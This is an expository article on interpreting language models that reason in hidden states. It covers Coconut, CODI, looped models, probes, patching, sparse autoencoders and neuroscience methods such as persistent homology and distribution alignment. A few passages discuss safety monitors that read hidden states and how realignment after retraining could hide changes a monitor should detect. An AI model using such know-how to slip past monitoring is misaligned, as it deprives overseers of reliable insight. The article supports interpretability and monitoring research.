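# Interpreting AI models that reason in hidden states instead of text

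## How can a model reason without words, and what makes its features hard to name?

In latent reasoning, an AI model carries out reasoning steps in vectors of numbers, known as hidden states, without writing them down as text. This can replace or supplement the written working that most reasoning models produce before they answer. In November 2026, Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab each announced a model that reasons this way (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Latent reasoning can save computation, but it also removes the text that researchers usually use to identify what is happening inside a model.

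A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector they started from. After any given layer, then, the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The vector at any point along the way is a hidden state. At the top of the stack an output layer, the matrix $W$, turns the last hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for every token in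 the vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack.

One pass through a model's layers provides little computation for a problem with several steps. Chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, gets around this limit. If the solution to a word problem is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24, a model that has written the first "2" can start its next pass from that result, which the previous pass had to work out. Attention lets later positions use earlier hidden states, but it only moves information up through the layers. A result that forms near the top can return to the bottom only as a token, unless the model uses latent reasoning, which provides another route.

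### Three designs

The ordinary recurrent network is the oldest. It keeps one hidden state and updates it at every time step from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

The matrices and the vector $b$ stay the same at every step, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Everything the network retains from earlier steps has to fit into $h_t$. If the inputs are words, each state can at least be paired with the word read at that step. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman plotted the path of such states as a small network read sentences. A recurrent network that steers through a maze has no words to pair with its states.

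Continuous thoughts bring the same kind of feedback into a language model. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the method under the name Coconut. The model reads the question as usual. A special marker then switches it into latent mode, where the last hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next, in the place where a token's embedding would go:

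$$\text{input}_t = e(x_t) \ \text{ in text}, \qquad \text{input}_t = h_{t-1} \ \text{ in latent mode}$$

Each vector fed back in this way is called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of these thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to text, and the model writes the answer.

A pretrained model hasn't been trained to reason this way, so Coconut removes the written steps a few at a time. In the first stage, the model trains on the question, the full written chain and the answer. With one thought per step, the next stage replaces "10 ÷ 5 = 2" with a single continuous thought and leaves the other two steps in words. Two stages later, three thoughts have replaced the whole written chain. The training loss counts only the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues point out that the objective therefore doesn't train a thought to compress the step it replaced, only to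 make the remaining text easier to predict. The first thought may hold the number 2, or it may hold something else that helps with that prediction.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains continuous thoughts by distillation, in which a student copies a teacher. One model plays both parts. As teacher, it learns to write the full chain and then the answer; as student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third loss term shrinks the absolute difference between the student's and teacher's hidden states in every layer at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues chose this position because the state just before the answer already reflects whatever the written steps contributed. They leave the last step out of the teacher's chain, since the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, and the student would have little reasoning to learn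 from. CODI also sends each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. The thoughts have no targets of their own, and the model produces six whether the written chain had two steps or five.

Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, add computation at each position where Coconut and CODI add positions. They apply the same block of layers several times for each token, and each application is one loop. In Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the block $M$ is the whole stack of layers and the prompt enters once:

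$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(k)} = M(h^{(k-1)})$$

The released models run four loops. During pretraining, the output layer makes a prediction after every loop, and each prediction counts towards the loss. A small gate learns when further loops no longer improve the prediction.

Huginn, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, supplies the prompt again at every loop. Two opening layers turn the prompt into a representation $e$. A block $R$ of four layers then updates a state that starts out as random noise, and two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction:

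$$s_0 \sim \text{noise}, \qquad s_k = R(e, s_{k-1})$$

With 32 loops, these eight layers amount to a stack 132 layers deep. Geiping and colleagues compare the rule to gradient descent, the standard method of improving a guess in small steps, which needs the data at every step to calculate the next improvement. They also pick the number of loops at random for each training sequence, so the closing layers learn to handle states from different numbers of loops.

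How a model receives the prompt affects what its hidden states need to contain, which matters for interpreting them. Huginn feeds the prompt in again at every loop, so its state doesn't have to keep it. Ouro feeds the prompt in only at the first loop, so its states must then hold the prompt as well as any intermediate results. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes a variant in which each loop starts from the state at the previous position, which lets several loops run in parallel. When this variant also left out the current token's embedding, it did worse than a model with no loops, and several training runs diverged. Ouro avoids that particular failure because it passes on a state that belongs to the same token.

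### How much a state can hold

All of these designs send a vector where written reasoning sends a token, and a vector can carry far more information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each carries at most 32,768 bits, nearly 2,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures of about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

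These figures are upper limits, but people too readily quote them as if they measured what a model thinks about. Huginn's starting state, for example, consists of 5,280 random numbers for each token, so it takes many bits to write down, yet it contains no information about the problem. How much of this capacity a trained model uses has to be measured. Training rewards a difference between states only if it changes later text, and there may be few such differences.

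### How features get their names

A feature is a direction or pattern in hidden states that stands for some property, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. In the simplest case it is a fixed vector $\phi$, and the product $\phi^\top h$ gives its strength in the state $h$. Besides correlation with the property, Barez and colleagues require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the associated behaviour. The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom qualify as features, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its states have dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

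A direction does not come with a name, but the output vocabulary is one source of names. $W$ converts the last hidden state into scores for tokens, and researchers can also apply it to a state from the middle of the computation to see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens. It is one of many readouts, where a readout is any map from a hidden state to words or to a named variable. If a direction raises the scores of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", it is reasonable to call it "French cities".

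The other main source is the text the model was reading at the time. Researchers run the model over a large body of writing, record how strong the feature is at each token, and read the passages where it peaks. Sparse autoencoders let them do this for a great many features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds hidden states from a long list of parts while using only a few parts at a time:

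$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\, z, \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $z$ is several times longer than $h$, and the last term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a candidate feature, but it starts as a vector with no label. A person, or more often another language model, writes the label after reading the passages on which the corresponding entry of $z$ is largest.

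A feature's label is only as reliable as the passages it is based on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that earlier work had linked to reasoning because they activated more strongly on reasoning text than on other text. Inserting a few of the associated tokens into ordinary text was enough to activate many of them. Paraphrasing the original passages could stop them from activating, even when the reasoning was intact. Many of these features apparently tracked phrasing that usually accompanies reasoning, such as "therefore" or "wait", but had been labeled as tracking the reasoning itself.

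Even when a model writes out all its reasoning, it is unclear which stretch of text corresponds to a given hidden state. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* that most sparse autoencoders work on single tokens, while a reasoning step spans many. Their autoencoder works on whole steps, and linear classifiers could predict a step's length, first token and even correctness from the resulting features. Token-level autoencoders failed to capture the length or first token.

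### Where the names run out

Suppose a looped model reads "6 × 4 =" and runs its block four times at the equals sign, producing four hidden states for that one token. A sparse autoencoder trained on all four states finds one feature that is strong only in the first loop and another that is strong only in the third. The first might represent "there is a multiplication to do" and the second "the product is ready". To find out, researchers collect the passages where each feature is strongest. Both sets show multiplications with the equals sign highlighted, so both features get the label "equals sign after a product". This procedure labels features by where they occur in the text, and these two occur in the same places. Sorting the states by loop keeps the features apart, but the loop number shows only when each feature is active, not what it represents.

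The output vocabulary does better here, because the model can make a different prediction after each loop. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracks these predictions in models that fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. In four examples, the predicted token moved towards the correct one over successive loops. In a fifth, the prediction started out correct and further loops made it wrong. So the states behind one token can differ in ways that affect the output. But the readout gives the word the model would write if it stopped at that loop, so an intermediate sum that the model would not write may not appear.

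Continuous thoughts also lack a highlighted token. Researchers can still list the questions on which a feature is strong at, say, the second thought, but those questions will share a topic, a length, a type of operation and a range of numbers, and any of these could be the label. In ordinary text, the highlighted word narrows the choice. In addition, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text has learned only from states computed from token embeddings, so its features may not suit states computed from other hidden states.

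*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) finds that projecting hidden-state thoughts onto the vocabulary often recovers the correct written steps. When projection fails, it is hard to tell why. The step may be absent, or it may be present in a form the output layer does not pick up. It may also involve a concept that people have no word for, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network could use such concepts consistently.

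Only the middle of the computation lacks text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the process in a continuous-thought model as a question $x$, then thoughts $z_1$ to $z_L$, then an answer $a$, where both $x$ and $a$ are plain text. Researchers choose the question, so they know every quantity that a correct solution would pass through, and they can read the answer. They can use this information to look for grounding, the outside evidence that gives a feature its meaning.

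### What can stand in for text

Task variables are the most direct substitute. For example, a model might answer problems of the form $a \times b + c$ after a few continuous thoughts. To test whether the first thought contains the product $a \times b$, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a labelled property from hidden states. They run the model on a thousand such problems, save the first thought from each, label it with the correct product, and fit one set of weights per possible product. They hold back some pairs of factors for the test. If the probe has seen 3 × 4 in training and assigns the held-back pair 2 × 6 to the same class, it has found something about the number 12 and not just memorised a pair. Running the same probe on the hidden state just before the first thought is also useful, because equal accuracy there would mean that the thought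 added nothing.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The product may be in the hidden state without affecting any later step. Activation patching tests this by replacing a hidden state with one from another run and checking whether the output changes. For example, the first thought from a run on 2 × 5 + 9, where the answer is 19, can be swapped into a run on 3 × 4 + 5, where the answer is 17. The model then continues with the original question still in view, so later steps can read the 5 from it. An answer of 15 would suggest that the transplanted state contributed only the product, 10, while an answer of 19 would suggest that it also contributed the 9.

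| Answer after the swap | What the later steps took from the swapped state |
|---|---|
| 17 | nothing that made a difference |
| 15 | the product: 10 + 5 |
| 13 | the first factor only: 2 × 4 + 5 |
| 20 | the second factor only: 3 × 5 + 5 |
| 21 | the number to add: 12 + 9 |
| 19 | the other problem's final answer |

An answer of 15 would be strong evidence that the model uses the state, and fairly strong evidence about what it uses the state for. But the model would also answer 15 if the state held only the two factors and the multiplication happened later, so we would need to examine the later states to tell whether this one held the product. An answer of 17 would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the state than it seems, because the model may have recomputed the product from the question. A nonsensical answer would be little evidence either way, because the mixture may have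 put the model in a condition that never occurred in training.

Another advantage of patching over deleting a thought is that patching keeps the number of computation steps the same. Deletion removes both the thought's content and a step of computation, and either loss could hurt the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, stresses this distinction, citing experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of a written chain on some tasks. Wang therefore gives the most weight to interventions that hold computation fixed and treats evidence from probes alone as suggestive, which seems right.

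Interventions can also show that a feature affects a model's answers when the feature isn't tied to a known task variable. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LSTR, a model that computes each latent step as the sum of a linear path and a few active sparse features. Removing only a few of the most active features lowered accuracy on grade-school word problems by up to 16.5%, while comparable removals in models without sparse features lowered it much less. The paper leaves labelling these features to future work, so their meaning is still unknown. They also account for only part of the computation. Switching off the entire sparse path reduced accuracy from 40.2% to 35.2%, while switching off the linear path reduced it to 0.3%. The 0.3% figure overstates how necessary a linear path is, because a model trained without one still reached 35.3%. But it does show that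 a list of active features can leave out much of what produces the answer in a model as trained.

The third and crudest substitute is behaviour. Researchers can sort hidden states by what the model goes on to do, such as whether it answers correctly, stops early or keeps looping, or follows an instruction. A feature that separates the groups gets a name such as "comes before a wrong answer". This name doesn't explain how the error arises, but it may be the one that matters for a monitor, which is a system that predicts from a model's text, actions or hidden states whether the model is doing something of concern. A monitor also has to keep working on inputs unlike the ones its builders had, and on models that have since had more training. Scoring a probe on held-back problems doesn't test for that, and neither does showing that a patch changes the answer.

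## What can the shape of unlabelled activity reveal?

Neuroscientists traditionally named brain cells much as language-model researchers name features. They recorded one cell at a time and noted what was happening when it fired. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, and a grid cell fires at regularly spaced places across the floor. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, are harder to name. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed recordings of 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Many neurons responded to the first vibration's frequency, to the decision, or to both, and the mixture differed from neuron to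 neuron. The individual numbers in a language model's hidden state are hard to name for the same reason.

The usual workaround was to select the neurons that responded significantly to one variable and average them. Two averages, one for the vibration and one for the decision, captured only 23% of the variance in the monkeys' firing rates. Single cells are also hard to follow over time. Dabagia, Kording and Dyer (2022) point out in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* that experimenters generally can't choose which cells they record, and that a cell in one animal may have no counterpart in another.

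Researchers can instead treat the whole population as one object. If an experiment records $N$ neurons, their firing rates at one moment define a point in an $N$-dimensional state space. As the animal moves, the point traces a path. Neurons excite and inhibit one another, so their rates rise and fall together, and the points fill only a small part of the space. Researchers can measure the shape of that part before they know what it represents.

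A hidden state is already a point of this kind, with the model's numbers in place of firing rates. A neuroscientist records a few hundred cells out of many thousands, but anyone with a model's weights can read every number in its hidden state, without measurement noise, on as many questions as they like.

### How many dimensions does the activity use?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard first step. It subtracts the average state and finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Kobak and colleagues write this as a compression problem. With the centred data in a matrix $X$, PCA finds a small matrix $D$ that squeezes each state into a few numbers, from which the transpose of $D$ rebuilds the original as closely as possible:

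$$L_{\text{PCA}} = \lVert X - D^\top D X \rVert^2$$

PCA needs no labels because this formula doesn't include the vibrations or decisions. Its first six components captured 69% of the variance in the monkey recordings.

The participation ratio turns the variances along the components, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, into an effective number of dimensions. (These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix.)

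$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose the variances are 8, 1 and 1. The square of their sum is 100, and the sum of their squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66, so the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. Three equal variances would give 3. The ratio is lower here because the points occupy three dimensions but mostly spread along one.

A high participation ratio can mislead because pure noise can produce one. Huginn's random starting state varies equally in every direction, so its ratio is close to 5,280, the highest possible value. A low ratio can also mislead. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* analysed 26 recording sessions from the visual cortex of mice, with 125 to 520 neurons in each. The activity stayed roughly steady for a while, then jumped to a different pattern. The paper concludes that researchers should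 measure dimensionality within and across these patterns rather than as one overall number.

The same advice applies to loops. Suppose a looped model's states after its first loop vary equally in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and its states after the fourth loop vary in the same way around an average 20 units away. Each loop alone has a participation ratio of 10. Pooling them raises the variance along the line between the two averages from 1 to 101, and the ratio falls to 110²/10,210, about 1.2. The main finding is that loop four differs from loop one, but someone who pooled the loops would conclude that the model was doing something almost one-dimensional. A direction with large variance isn't necessarily important, and methods based on variance tend to favour simple features.

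Nor do the components come one to a variable. In the monkey data they mixed the vibration, the decision and the passage of time. Demixed PCA, the method that Kobak and colleagues introduced to separate them, asks for a different reconstruction:

$$L_{\text{dPCA}} = \sum_\phi \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

Here $X_\phi$ replaces each state with an average over the trials that share a value of the variable $\phi$, such as the vibration's frequency. The matrix $D_\phi$ compresses the state, and $F_\phi$ rebuilds the average from the compressed state. This method does need labels, because computing the averages requires knowing which vibration the monkey felt on each trial.

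In a looped model, the loop number is already known, so demixed PCA could use it as a label to separate activity that changes with the loop from activity that changes with the question. But to find a component for the product $a \times b$, the researcher would first have to propose that product as a label. That is reasonable for arithmetic but much harder for a question where nobody knows which intermediate quantities to expect.

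### The head-direction ring

PCA and the participation ratio can't distinguish a ring from a disc, even though specifying a position on a ring takes one number, the angle, and a disc requires two. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, and so do points spread evenly over the area inside it, so both have a participation ratio of 2.

Persistent homology can distinguish a real hole in the data from a chance gap between points. It places a small ball around each data point and grows all the balls at the same rate. If the points lie on a ring, neighbouring balls merge into a band with a hole in the middle, and the hole closes only when the balls are large. Chance gaps close much sooner. A hole that stays open over a wide range of ball sizes is therefore probably a real property of the data.

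Researchers used this method on the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, a region rich in head-direction cells. They recorded from seven mice foraging in an open space and counted spikes in windows of about 100 milliseconds. They kept every thalamic cell the electrodes picked up, regardless of what it responded to. This gave them between 10 and 37 cells in three of the mice. The cloud of states had one long-lived hole. They then fitted a closed curve to the cloud, marked it off evenly from 0 to $2\pi$ from an arbitrary starting point, and gave each moment's state the value of the nearest point on the curve.

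The calculation up to this point had not used the mouse's behaviour. The researchers then compared the values with the head angle they had tracked, and the two matched closely once they had chosen the starting point and direction of travel to fit. In one session, the position on the ring, which was found without labels, accounted for about 94% of the shared variation between these head-direction cells, while the measured head angle accounted for about 75%. The difference may arise because a mouse's internal sense of direction is sometimes wrong, or because the tracking was inaccurate.

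A ring could reflect the input, since a turning head returns to where it started. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes shapes that periodic inputs impose from shapes that the network generates itself. Recordings made during sleep help to separate the two. During REM sleep, when the mice received no information about direction, their activity stayed on essentially the same ring. During non-REM sleep it spread over a cone, where the angle still followed head direction and the distance from the tip followed the overall firing rate. The ring therefore seems to come from the brain's own circuitry, though we can't tell from the recordings whether the thalamus produces it alone.

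*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* repeated the label-free decoding in another region, the postsubiculum, but started from cells already identified as head-direction cells. The mouse study didn't select individual cells this way, but it did choose a region where earlier work had found head-direction cells.

### The grid-cell torus

A grid cell's firing repeats at regular intervals across the floor as a rat moves. If the rat walks one interval straight along the pattern, the cells that share that pattern return to the joint state they started from. The same happens along a second direction. A surface that closes on itself in two directions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and theorists had predicted that the joint activity of grid cells would form one. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for it in recordings of 7,671 cells from three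 rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022).

They first identified the grid cells by mapping each cell's firing against the rat's position and grouping cells whose maps repeated in the same way, so this step did use labels. This produced six groups, called modules. Excluding cells that also responded to head direction left 65 to 149 cells per module in the open-field recordings.

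From there the analysis used only neural activity. Gardner and colleagues reduced each module's activity to six principal components, picked 1,200 representative moments and grew balls around the corresponding points. In all six modules, four features lasted longer as the balls grew than any in 1,000 control datasets, made by shifting each cell's activity in time independently. The four were one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity, the features expected of a torus.

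The two-dimensional surface needs six components because a grid pattern is roughly the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, and the population needs a cosine and a sine for each wave. The number of principal components can therefore be several times the number of encoded variables, even when the data are clean.

Counting holes doesn't fully identify a shape either, because a hollow sphere with two hoops attached has one piece, two circular holes and one cavity, just as a torus does. Gardner and colleagues therefore calculated two angles for each moment, one around each circular hole, and found that the vast majority of cells each fired at a single place on the resulting torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the open field better than the rat's actual position did. The torus also persisted in five modules during REM sleep and in four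 during slow-wave sleep, and cells largely kept their places on it.

In one module, the torus seemed to vanish during slow-wave sleep when the analysis included all 111 cells, but it reappeared in the 69 that fired in bursts. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that brain rhythms play a key role in making the torus appear, although shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect. A missing shape is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the corresponding variable, because the variable may be present in a subset of cells or at a different timescale.

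Later work in mice relied less on behaviour. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the two-dimensional torus in neural activity while head-fixed mice ran on a wheel, even though their movement had only one dimension. The paper argues that researchers can use topology to pick out groups of cells with a common function in a large recording.

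Applying this to a language model would require hidden states that sample the shape densely. The mice provided such samples by turning their heads through every angle. The product of two whole numbers jumps from value to value, so a model that stored it might show separate clusters instead of a surface. Questions about days of the week or hours on a clock would be better candidates for a ring. Researchers would also have to isolate the relevant feature. Gardner and colleagues could set cells aside, but because of superposition, dropping some of a hidden state's numbers would not isolate one feature. Researchers would first need to find the right few directions in the state space, and would probably need labels to do so.

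### What a shape leaves open

Even a perfect ring doesn't say that it stands for head direction. The hours of a day form a ring as well, and so do the phases of a stride. In the mouse study the name came from the tracked head angle. Knowing the right name would still not fix the values, because if $\theta$ is the true angle and $\alpha$ the position on the ring, the shape alone allows

$$\alpha = \theta + c \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha = -\theta + c$$

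for any constant $c$. These are the rotations and reflections that leave a ring looking the same. Even this much depends on the network devoting equal lengths of the ring to equal angles. The mice's brains did so, but without that property any stretching of the scale would be allowed too.

*An Algorithm Board in Neural Decoding* (2025) decoded animals' positions from brain recordings without supervision. The decoded path had the right form but was roughly a mirror image of the true one, reflected about the midline of the space the animal moved in, so it placed the animal on the wrong side.

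A little outside evidence can fix this. On a ring, two moments with known angles determine both the constant and the direction, unless the angles are equal or exactly opposite. Similarly, a researcher who found a ring in the states of a latent reasoning model could fix its values with a handful of labelled questions, but those questions would only calibrate the ring. Showing that it tracks the day of the week, rather than another quantity that cycles with it, would take questions in which the two don't change together. The researcher would also need an intervention to show that the model uses the ring. Dabagia and colleagues raise the same doubt about brains, where it is often unclear whether a low-dimensional variable is part of how a circuit works or only a concise description of its activity.

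### Comparing distances

If researchers already understand one system, they can use it to interpret another. Representational similarity analysis does this by comparing distances between states. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, the researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the activity pattern for each, and fills a square table with the dissimilarity of every pair. One common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. The researcher then makes the same table for a second system, or for a hypothesis, and correlates the entries:

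$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(h_i, h_j), \qquad S(A,B) = \operatorname*{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}\right)$$

According to *Representational geometry*, the method's advantage is that researchers don't have to match neurons in one brain to neurons in another, or to units in a computer model. The two systems can have different numbers of units. Both tables must list the same stimuli in the same order, which is easy to arrange for a language model because it can be given any list of questions. *THINGSvision*, a software package for extracting activations from neural networks, already applies the analysis to networks that process images, and the calculation is the same for any vector.

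If a continuous thought represents the product in a multiplication problem, then the problems 3 × 4, 2 × 6 and 5 × 5, with products 12, 12 and 25, have predicted pairwise distances of 0, 13 and 13. If the measured distances between the thoughts are 0.2, 3.1 and 3.0, their correlation with the prediction is above 0.99. A rival hypothesis, that the thought represents only the first factor, predicts distances of 1, 2 and 3, and its correlation is 0.85. Three problems can't separate these hypotheses convincingly, and a researcher who tried only the second might have been satisfied with it. A hundred problems would give 4,950 pairs, but if larger products also came with longer questions, it would still be hard to tell whether the thoughts represented the product or the question length. Researchers have to choose problems for which the candidate variables predict different distances.

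Symmetry limits this method as well. The distance table would be the same whether a thought stored the product or the product with its sign reversed. Rotating the whole set of states wouldn't change the table either. If every state were equally far from every other, shuffling the questions would also leave the table unchanged, so we couldn't use it to match states to answers.

Comparing latent reasoning with written reasoning would also require matching thoughts to steps. The number of thoughts CODI produces doesn't depend on the length of the written chain, so its third thought, for example, has no obvious counterpart in the text. Researchers could score every thought against every written step across a few hundred questions and look for the best pairs, but this assumes that a given thought does the same job on every question. If the model finishes the multiplication in the second thought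 on easy problems and in the fourth on hard ones, the match would be split between those two thoughts, and the analysis could miss a step that the model performs every time.

### Matching distributions

Sometimes there is no list of matched items. For example, a person who has lost the use of an arm can't supply the movements normally used to train a brain decoder. Distribution alignment decoding works without them, using a principle that code breakers have long used. If each letter in a long English message has been replaced with a symbol, the most frequent symbol probably stands for "e". The code breaker can infer this from the statistics of English, without any examples of decoded messages.

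For movements, the method first reduces the neural activity to a few dimensions, which gives a state $z$ for each moment. Separately, it takes a typical set of movements, which could come from another occasion. It then searches through rotations $R$ for the one that makes the two distributions most alike:

$$\hat{R} = \arg\min_R \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{Rz},\; p_{\text{movement}}\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Penn Engineering's *Researchers Use WWII Code-Breaking Techniques to Interpret Brain Data* describes the experiment, in which three rhesus macaques reached from a central point to targets around it. Under some conditions the method did as well as an ordinary decoder trained on matched pairs of activity and movement, and occasionally it did better.

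All of this works only if the two distributions have the same shape, and that shape is asymmetric enough to fit in only one way. If a monkey reaches equally often to eight evenly spaced targets, turning the whole pattern by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. Counting reflections, sixteen mappings fit equally well, and fifteen of them are wrong. A decoder built on one of the wrong ones could fit perfectly and still move the arm left whenever the monkey meant to move it right. More generally, Dabagia and colleagues say the problem has no well-defined answer when the shared structure is missing, too sparse or too imprecise. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment* (2019) introduces a successor method that matches clusters of states as well as the overall distribution. According to Dabagia and colleagues, it finds the right rotation faster and more reliably, though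 matching clusters wouldn't help if there were eight identical ones evenly spaced in a circle.

Arithmetic shows how this might work for continuous thoughts. If a model multiplies all 64 ordered pairs of numbers from 2 to 9, the product 12 comes up four times and 49 only once. A researcher who found clusters of states could try to match them to products by comparing their sizes with these frequencies. But 18 and 24 also come up four times each, so frequency alone would not show which of those three clusters corresponds to which product. In this example, the researcher knows the product for every question and would do better with a linear probe. The method would be more useful when the possible intermediate results are known but not when each one occurs, for instance on problems whose steps a model can do in several orders.

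The mapping must also be restricted. A very flexible mapping can make almost any smooth distribution look like any other, so a good match under one means little. For brains, a rotation is a reasonable guess when two recordings capture the same activity through different cells. Researchers would have to test whether a rotation relates the hidden states of two language models.

This limit matters for monitoring. Neuroscientists want alignment partly so that a decoder keeps working as electrodes lose contact with cells. Similarly, realigning a model's new states with its old ones after more training could help a monitor keep working without its builders having to label everything again. Dabagia and colleagues warn, however, that a powerful alignment network can weaken distinctive new features because it pulls the new data towards the old. That may not matter for moving a robotic arm, but it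 could hide the changes a safety monitor is meant to detect.

Matching distributions also ignores the order in which states occur. Dabagia and colleagues give an example in which activity visits the same three regions of state space in two different sequences. A distribution-matching method can align the two even though their paths differ. Similarly, a model that multiplied and then added might pass through much the same states as one that added and then multiplied. To tell them apart, we would need to look at how each state leads to the next.

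## What can the dynamics of hidden states reveal?

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. That makes it a dynamical system, which is a state together with a rule that produces the next state:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. Methods that study the shape of activity use only the states a network visited. The rule $F$ also determines where the network would go from other states, how quickly a small disturbance would fade, and whether a difference between two states would still affect the network ten steps later. Researchers can work all of this out before assigning a meaning to any state.

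### Where the state stops moving

When a network has hundreds of units, $F$ is too complicated to understand from its weights. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) starts from fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged. Close to a fixed point, even a very nonlinear network behaves almost linearly, and linear systems are easy to analyse.

Some fixed points are attractors, which pull in nearby states from every direction. Others are saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along one or a few. A saddle resembles a mountain pass: a ball rolling up to it slows down near the top and then falls into one valley or the other. Running a network until it stops will find attractors but not saddles, so Sussillo and Barak search for both by measuring how far each state would move in one step:

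$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. The researcher runs the trained network on its task, picks a few hundred of the states it visits, and uses an optimiser to adjust each one until $q$ is as small as possible. The weights stay frozen and the input stays at a chosen value, often zero. Some searches end at a slow point, where $q$ is tiny but not zero. Slow points matter too, because a state that barely drifts during the task is a good enough memory for most tasks.

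The next step is to compute the Jacobian $J$ at each of these points. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in unit $i$ at the next step for a small change in unit $j$ now. A small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point then develops as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t$$

An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. After $k$ steps, a displacement along that direction has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$.

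| Eigenvalue | What happens to a small displacement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | fades quickly: 3% remains after 5 steps |
| 0.99 | fades slowly: 37% remains after 100 steps |
| 1 | stays |
| 1.1 | grows: 2.6 times as large after 10 steps |
| the pair $\cos 18° \pm i \sin 18°$ | circles, once every 20 steps |

(Sussillo and Barak work in continuous time, where $F$ gives the state's velocity instead of the next state. A direction that stays put then has eigenvalue 0 instead of 1.)

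A network of two units is enough to show how this identifies a memory. Let

$$h_{t+1} = W h_t + x_t, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rule is linear, so its Jacobian is $W$ everywhere. $W$ maps $(1, 1)$ to itself and $(1, -1)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$, so these directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, respectively.

Suppose the network is at zero and an input puts it at $(2, 0)$, which equals $(1, 1) + (1, -1)$. With no further input, the state moves to $(1.5, 0.5)$, then $(1.25, 0.75)$, and on towards $(1, 1)$. If an input of $(0, 4)$ arrives later, the state ends up near $(3, 3)$. Each unit settles at half the total input the network has received. The component along $(1, 1)$ stores a running total, while the component along $(1, -1)$, which records which unit received the input, fades. Every state of the form $(c, c)$ is a fixed point, and these points form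 a line attractor.

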